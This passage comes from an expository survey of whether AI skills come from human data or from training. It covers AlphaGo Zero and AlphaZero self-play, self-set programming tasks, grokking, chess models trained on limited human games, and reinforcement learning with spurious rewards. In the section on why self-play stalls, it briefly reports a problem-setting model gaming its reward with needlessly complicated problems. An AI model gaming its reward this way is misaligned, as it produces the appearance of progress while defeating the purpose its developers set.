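The gain from brackets lasted through 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and was still 0.6 points in the model with 7 billion weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent improvement in grammar, although earlier researchers thought brackets taught models something like it. The useful warm-ups all required the model to find a particular place earlier in a sequence, and the models became better at retrieving things from earlier in a text. Removing duplicates only requires keeping track of which tokens have appeared. That may be why it did so much harm here, although Jiang and colleagues had found it helpful in smaller models.

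These experiments are good evidence that a language model can learn some of its basic skills without human writing. But the gains were small and depended on the human text the models were trained on afterwards. When Yamaguchi and colleagues pretrained models only on code and mathematics, the benefit of the bracket warm-up fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

### Limits and criticism

The classical theorems still hold, so no amount of computation will reveal the result of an unrecorded coin toss. But computation can make the consequences of existing information available. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improving AI systems, accepts this. It treats the theorems as an upper limit and notes that different search methods can make different parts of the same information accessible.

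Whether an answer was "already in the data" therefore depends on how much time someone has to work it out. For somebody with unlimited time, the primes are already in the product, but they are unavailable to everyone else until somebody finds them. Defenders of the corpus view can count anything that could be found with unlimited time as already in the data, but they would then also have to say that the rules of chess contain every good game anyone has played.

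Epiplexity also depends on the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A model that sees only the prices may learn a great deal from the program's output, but the epiplexity can fall sharply if the model also receives the code. A dataset's epiplexity is therefore defined only relative to a learner and a computing budget. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle, but not what it takes to learn it.

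A large amount of structure can also be useless for a given purpose. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task, since a model could learn a great deal about chess openings and be no better at chemistry. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) makes a related criticism of an attempt to use an approximation of epiplexity as a training objective, finding that a good criterion for extracting structure is not necessarily a good one for making that structure useful.

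Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the original paper, call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between the text's estimated epiplexity and the model's average score on seven tests. With only five points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

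They also tried to create useful data using only a model. One copy of GPT-2 wrote text, a second copy learned from it, and the first received a reward for text that raised the estimated epiplexity. After further training on each of a set of language tests, the second copy's average score rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain did not depend on the reward.

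*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a larger effect from a similar idea. A model learned to write new documents based on those in a fixed corpus, such as a programming tutorial from a research paper. Training on both the old and new documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that an unlimited supply of fresh text would have brought. The model had no stronger model to learn from, and the paper attributes the gain to more efficient use of the same data.

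In both cases, the process began with human writing. When Su and colleagues repeated their experiment with two networks that had random weights instead of GPT-2's, the average score fell by only 0.3 points.

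## Systems trained without human examples

Games provide the clearest evidence that a system can become highly skilled without human examples. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without using any human games. It learned by **self-play**, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns from games it plays against itself.

*SPADE* (2026) mentions an early example of self-play, TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the 1990s. But Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues point out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the strong self-play programs before theirs also relied on hand-designed features.

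### How AlphaGo Zero learns

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround more territory than their opponent. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current position and the last few before it. It outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves, including a pass, and a score for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

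Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network scores that position. At each step along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + *c* × P × √N / (1 + *n*).

Q is the average score of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for it. The search has tried this move *n* times and all the available moves N times in total, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as *n* grows, so the choice of move gradually comes to depend mostly on Q.

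Suppose there are only two moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Every position reached through A scores 0.1, and every position reached through B scores 0.6. If *c* is 1 and an untried move has a Q of zero, the first five simulations try A. The sixth tries B, and most of the rest do too because B scores higher. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 15 times and B 85 times. It therefore gives B a probability of 0.85, although the network gave it 0.2.

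The program chooses moves this way for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*.

Here *z* is the result of the game, 1 or −1, and *v* is the score the network gave the position. For each move, π is the probability from the search and *p* is the probability from the network. A further term keeps the weights small. In the example, the second part of the loss is 1.40, and it would fall to 0.42 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The network learns to propose immediately the moves that it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better proposals.

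A loop like this could reinforce its own mistakes. The game results counteract this because the rules determine who wins, regardless of what the network predicted. The program also tests each new version in 400 games against the best one so far, and uses the new version to generate games only if it wins more than 55% of the test games.

### Results against programs that learned from people

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. This version won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

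Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

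AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network and self-play but started from human games. It also used hand-designed features, so its defeat does not prove that the human games held it back.

For a better comparison, the researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in amateur games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the network trained by self-play for three days predicted 49.0%. But the self-play program needed less than 24 hours of training to beat a similar player built on the network trained on human games. By the end of its training, it also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

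Predicting a professional's moves is therefore a different skill from playing well. But the two networks differed in both the games they learned from and what they learned to copy. One copied the moves people made in their games, while the other copied the results of a search in its own games. The search may have mattered more than the absence of human examples.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard sequences of moves in the corners. About 47 hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals often play, but it later switched to a variation that was new to them. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early. Since it had no human games to copy, the similarities between its play and theirs must come from the game itself.

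### Chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They called the new program AlphaZero and trained a separate copy for each game, with almost identical settings. Each copy then played 100 games against a leading program.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
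|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. AlphaZero used no human games, but it learned very little from each of the 44 million games of chess it played against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

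### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a way of scoring finished games, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. AlphaZero did not use this last fact, so it was not essential.

The rules of the game explain little of the program's skill, since a beginner who has read them still plays badly. They were much more useful as a simulator. A computer can apply them perfectly and almost instantly, so the program could look ahead without error and play millions of games. The rules also determine who won each game, so nobody had to judge whether a move was good.

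The network's design greatly affected AlphaGo Zero's playing strength. The researchers trained four networks on the same collection of self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points, and having one network both propose moves and score positions added about 600 more. The newer type came from image-recognition research that used labelled photographs, so human data influenced AlphaGo Zero indirectly, through its designers' choice of network.

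Search contributes at least as much to the program's strength. Without it, the finished program loses 2,130 Elo points and falls slightly below AlphaGo Fan. That figure doesn't include the contribution of search during training, when it provided the moves for the network to learn.

By the test of removing an ingredient, human games deserve no credit for AlphaGo Zero's play, because it trained without them. This refutes any version of the corpus view that says a learned system can only be as intelligent as its human examples. People did invent Go, the search method and the network, as defenders of the view can reply, but these are the rules of the game and parts of the learning procedure, not examples of play. People dispute how much this shows about tasks other than games. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as a sign of how fast AI could advance, while the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one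 game could show much about general intelligence.

### A chess program that learned from labels

A system can also become very good at chess without playing any games in training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. Producing these 15.3 billion labels would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the labels.

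The largest model plays whichever move it predicts to be best, without looking further ahead. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It could not have reached this rating by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. The training positions came from human games, but Stockfish evaluated them, so the model could become much stronger than most of the people whose games it used.

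Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Source of its skill | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | Stockfish's labels | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Search and a trained network | – | 2711 |

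The programs differ in size and in the information they get about the game, so small gaps in strength mean little. But the transformer is about 400 points weaker than its teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues think a system trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the program that labels its data. AlphaZero's network also learns from a search, but that search uses the network's latest version, so it improves as the network does.

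Human knowledge is still useful in chess, even with self-play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) uses a version of Stockfish that learned to evaluate positions from an older version, which relied on human rules of thumb. The paper reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 on one list in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero was rated 3444.

### Programming tasks that a model sets itself

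Few problems outside games have a perfect simulator and a clear winner, but computer programming comes close, because a computer can run a program and check its output. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this to train a language model on tasks that the model itself generated.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns the input 1, 2, 3 into the output 2, 1. In one kind of task, the model works out the output from the program and the input. In another, it finds an input that makes the program produce a given output. In a third, it sees several inputs with their outputs and writes the program. Infinitely many programs would fit those examples, just as several rules fitted the lamp and its switches, so the model also writes a hint when it sets this kind of task.

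The same model sets the tasks and solves them. As a solver, it gets a reward for correct answers. As a setter, it gets a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75. Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn nothing, because there is little to learn from them.

Every model in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero study had already been pretrained on human text and code. In the training that followed, the only example they supplied was a program that returns its input, and they say that even this was unnecessary. *SPADE* accordingly lists Absolute Zero among "fully data-free methods", but "zero data" describes only this later stage, and the results depended heavily on the pretraining.

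| Base model | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The scores are averages over programming and mathematics tests. Llama is slightly larger than the middle Qwen model, but the same self-play helped it less than a third as much. The joint view predicts this kind of interaction between data and procedure.

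Zhao and colleagues report that their 7-billion-weight Coder model scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the same version as the earlier model, it reached only about 46.8. Self-set tasks were a good but incomplete substitute for the problems chosen by people.

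### Why self-play stalls

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days, but language models that set their own problems tend to stop improving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model that sets the problems, which learns to earn its reward with needlessly complicated ones that teach the solver nothing. Self-play in Go avoids this because a player can beat its opponent only by playing better. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy has also risen and then collapsed during reinforcement learning on code.

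Bailey and colleagues gave the model a third role, as a guide that scores each invented problem. The guide gives higher scores to problems that are clean, natural and relevant to target problems the solver has not yet solved. They tested this on formal mathematics, where a computer checks every proof. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights had solved more problems than a model with 671 billion weights could solve with four attempts per problem.

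This is probably the strongest result so far for self-play with language models, but it relies more on human input than Absolute Zero does. The target problems determine what the model practises for, and its judgement of what is "natural" in mathematics presumably comes from human text.

### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the base model as well, starting with two transformers with random weights. The first, the generator, writes short programs in an eight-instruction language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the second transformer, the learner, trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

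The researchers based the generator's reward on a comparison between each new sequence and what the learner had recently learned. To calculate it, they multiplied the gradient for the sequence, weight by weight, by the change in the learner's weights since halfway through the training so far, then added up the results and ignored the sign of the total. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but that would have favoured random bytes, which contain nothing to learn.

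Suppose the learner has two weights, and recent training has changed the first by 0.3 and left the second unchanged. Leaving out a scaling factor, a sequence with a gradient of (−2, 1) scores |−2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0| = 0.6. A sequence with a gradient of (0, 5) scores zero, however large its effect on the second weight. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient near zero, so it also scores near zero.

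The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily with the computation *C* spent on self-play, roughly following

loss = E + A*C*^(−α),

where E is a floor that more computation does not lower. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor, was comparable to that of models trained directly on such data. When the researchers drew programs from a fixed distribution instead of a trained generator, the learner improved much more slowly. Both versions had access to the same programs, so the advantage came from choosing programs to suit the learner.

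Cowsik and colleagues still influenced the outcome by picking this reward after trying several others, and by using web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. But neither network trained on any natural data, so this is a much better example of "zero data" than Absolute Zero. It also goes further than the warm-ups on cellular automata, whose benefits appeared only after training on human text.

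The learner cannot have learned facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France, because no program in its training could provide them. The researchers think it learned general patterns, such as copying and nesting, that occur in many kinds of data. It could also learn simple new tasks from examples in its input. It gained this ability without human examples, but answering a question in English would require much more.

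### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest attempt to extend self-play beyond games. It aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with the methods DeepMind used for games, and investors value it at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). The company calls the systems it hopes to build "superlearners". *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer.

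In June 2026, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, it gave six people the title of cofounder, although none of them had helped found the company (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*).

The company's plans and resources are not evidence that the approach works outside games. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. In Silver and Sutton's example, somebody has to bake a cake to find out whether a recipe is good, and no system can test 44 million recipes that way. Ineffable Intelligence will need either simulators accurate enough to replace the real world or a method that learns far more from each attempt.

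## What training adds to human data

AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so its skill must have come from elsewhere. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes it much harder to tell what training adds. Some researchers have addressed this by controlling the data. They invent the facts a model reads, choose every sum it sees, or limit the skill of the people who produced its examples.

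### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies until the models could recite them almost perfectly. Then they trained the models further to answer questions about half of the people, such as which city someone was born in, and tested them on the other half. The models had also memorised the biographies of this second half, which contained all the answers.

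A model with 124 million weights got only 9.7% of the answers right. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Rewriting the biographies worked much better, although it added no new facts.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
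| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to predict each person's employer from the numbers inside the network as it read a biography. When each person had only one biography, the predictions were right less than 3% of the time until just before the employer's name, where they were right almost every time. The model had in effect learned that somebody who was born on a certain date and studied a certain subject at MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only a name lacks those clues. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, they could predict the employer from the name alone.

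The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers mixed questions about the first half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, with only one biography per person in the training data.

In every case, the corpus contained the facts and the model stored them. Whether the model could use them depended on how the researchers arranged the text and when they introduced the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that varied wording does not have to come from people, since a small model with no knowledge of a person can reword the biography. This weakens a possible reply from supporters of the corpus view, that human writing already has plenty of variety because many people have described facts such as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace in their own words.

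Models that learned from real text show signs of the same problem. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three older open models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A question counted as memorised if the model could recite its answer options word for word. Accuracy was 47.2% lower on the memorised questions, although these seemed to be easier than the rest. This is only a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people.

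### A method that none of the examples state

A network can also learn a method that does not appear in its data. A clear example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 6, counting past 6 returns to 0, so 5 + 4 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon memorised its examples but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it started getting nearly all the unseen sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

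Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and turned addition into rotation. With seven numbers, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees, so 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Adding them gives 463 degrees, which is a full turn plus 103 degrees, the position of 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles using a rule from school trigonometry:

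cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less. With 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so one circle barely separates them from the right one. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several circles, each with steps of a different size. Mathematicians call the resulting waves Fourier components. For 5 + 4 with seven numbers, three circles give these scores:

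| Answer | Steps of 1/7 turn | Steps of 2/7 turn | Steps of 3/7 turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network that worked with 113 numbers relied on five step sizes. Removing the components for those five left it no better than guessing, while removing all the others instead slightly improved its performance.

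The examples contained only sums and answers, and nobody built circles or cosines into the network. But the training method affected the result. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so gradually removes memorised answers that the network no longer needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the delayed improvement did not occur.

A network's design can affect which method it learns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition without using these trigonometric rules. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator learned to add numbers in pictures using similar waves.

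Modular addition is good evidence that training can produce a method that people did not put in the data. A defender of the corpus view can correctly say that the pattern was already in the sums and that mathematicians knew how to turn addition into rotation, but the network had no access to what mathematicians knew. We can infer little from it about how often this happens in language models, because few of their tasks have such a neat solution.

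### Outplaying the people in the data

Every sum in that experiment was correct. Human examples contain mistakes, and we might expect a model that copies people to make the same ones.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on the written moves of online games, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

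The models beat the players whose games they were trained on only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a move other than the most likely one. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move.

Suppose 100 players have reached the same position. Forty play the best move, and the other sixty split evenly among six mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time and each mistake 10% of the time. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the best move's share to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. Near zero, the model plays the best move almost every time. This is in effect a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the other votes are split among six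 mistakes.

Suppose fifty players fall into the same trap, forty play the best move and ten play something else. The trap gets the most votes, so a low-temperature model falls into it every time and does worse than the average player. Voting also fails if the players are too alike, because a hundred copies of one player vote as that player would.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games lacked variety. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than those rated up to 1000. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, which voting can remove. They suggest that random errors do not explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000 in the same way, and voting cannot supply ideas that most of the voters lack.

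This is the corpus view's best explanation of how a model can outperform everyone it learned from, because the players' combined choices contained the skill even though no single player had it. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising". But the learning procedure still matters, because most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, and the model has to learn which positions are similar before it can combine the players' choices. Sutskever's idea of extrapolating from ordinary people to a much wiser one would require more than combining their choices by vote.

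### Reinforcement learning and the base model

AlphaGo Zero began reinforcement learning with random weights, but language models normally start from a base model. Reinforcement learning might then create new abilities or bring out ones the base model already has.

To investigate this, researchers give each model many attempts at the same problem. **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

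pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail on a single try. In 1,000 tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 90%, we could say that the model has learned to solve the problem, or that it could already solve it but rarely did.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, Minerva, the largest base model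 was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

Here is a made-up example with two problems that shows how training can raise one score and lower the other.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

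The model now solves problem A much more reliably because it mostly uses the approach that works there, but it no longer uses the approach that occasionally solved problem B.

Yue and colleagues read one base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution contained a correct chain of reasoning, so the model was not just guessing. They also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base model was already likely to produce. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

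Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result from training with rewards. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. In these experiments, new examples expanded the range of problems the model could solve and rewards did not, which favours the corpus view.

More recent tests have found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those pass@64 figures would be consistent with a test of 30 problems, in which case the drop would be one problem.

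### Longer training and larger models

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let the trained models overtake their base models. Researchers at Nvidia took up the question in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the extra training could expand what models were able to solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stalled or began to fall.

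In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion weights, without giving it human solutions to copy. Early in training, the model solved a growing share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024), which contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can only narrow what a model can do. That share then levelled off, while the single-attempt score kept rising. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A version with 104 billion weights scored 71.7% after 5,200 steps.

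Tang and colleagues call the early stage "discovery" and the later one "sharpening", and suggest that this distinction settles the debate. But they also describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" in the base model, which is close to what the other side believes. A higher pass@1024 could mean the model has learned something new, or that the chance of it producing a given solution has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand.

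*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looked at the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number of them became solvable during reinforcement learning. The base model would probably have solved some of these on a retest, without any training. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, and has about a 23% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts.

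The same paper has stronger evidence from changing which problems the model trained on. When the researchers used only the problems that the model found hardest, its overall pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower it. The paper therefore attributes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw to overtraining on problems the model can already solve, rather than to a general limit on reinforcement learning.

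### Rewards that contain no information

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, the reward might not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, with several kinds of reward. They measured how much its accuracy changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
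|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often | 27.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding the most common answer is a version of the chess players' vote in which the model's own attempts are the votes. The coin-toss reward is much more surprising because it gives no information about mathematics.

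Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in the model's use of computer code to reason, even though it could not run the code. Before this training, 65% of its answers used code. These were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28.0%. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers that used code to over 90%. This increase cannot be the whole explanation. If every answer had used code and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by 0.35 × (60.9 − 28.0), or 11.5 points, but rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4.

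In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, often to within a fifth of its old value. A token with a probability of 1% then cannot go much above 1.2%, while a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

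*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two rival explanations for why a model improved when trained with random rewards, and leaves the question open. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. The other is that strong models can improve with random rewards whether or not they belong to the Qwen family, and that the effect of clipping is too small to explain this.

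With random rewards, Llama and Olmo models improved little or got worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly worked better than the weaker ones, which changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. The 21-point gain is therefore a good reason to distrust both old tests and experiments on a single family of models, but it does not show that models never learn anything from rewards.

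*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) deliberately uses the effect. It trains models with random rewards to measure how much they can improve without any information about which answers are right.

### Building long solutions from short steps

With a commercial model, nobody can be sure what the base model had already learned. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented puzzle. The aim is to reduce a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these, one after another.

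The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching the right letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder puzzles one step at a time took more tokens than that. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" directly, and it reused these shortcuts in later puzzles.

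Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but soon levelled off. A successful attempt can include an invalid step, which the model then learns to imitate too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

Reinforcement learning still depended on what the base model had learned in pretraining. It did not reliably produce the shortcuts when the pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row, even if single reductions were just as common.

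The researchers repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts at each. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that it had never needed in training.

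This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build methods that a base model does not use in practice. A sceptic can point out that the length limit created the difficulty and that the model learned a shorter way of doing something it could already do. But we usually count the shortcuts people learn in mathematics as new skills.

Other experiments differ on how much help the model needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems with three to five parts only if the model had already seen some with two parts. Knowing how to solve each part separately was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem needed a new strategy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora had more success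 with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training and to find solutions with unfamiliar structures.

### What would count as a new ability

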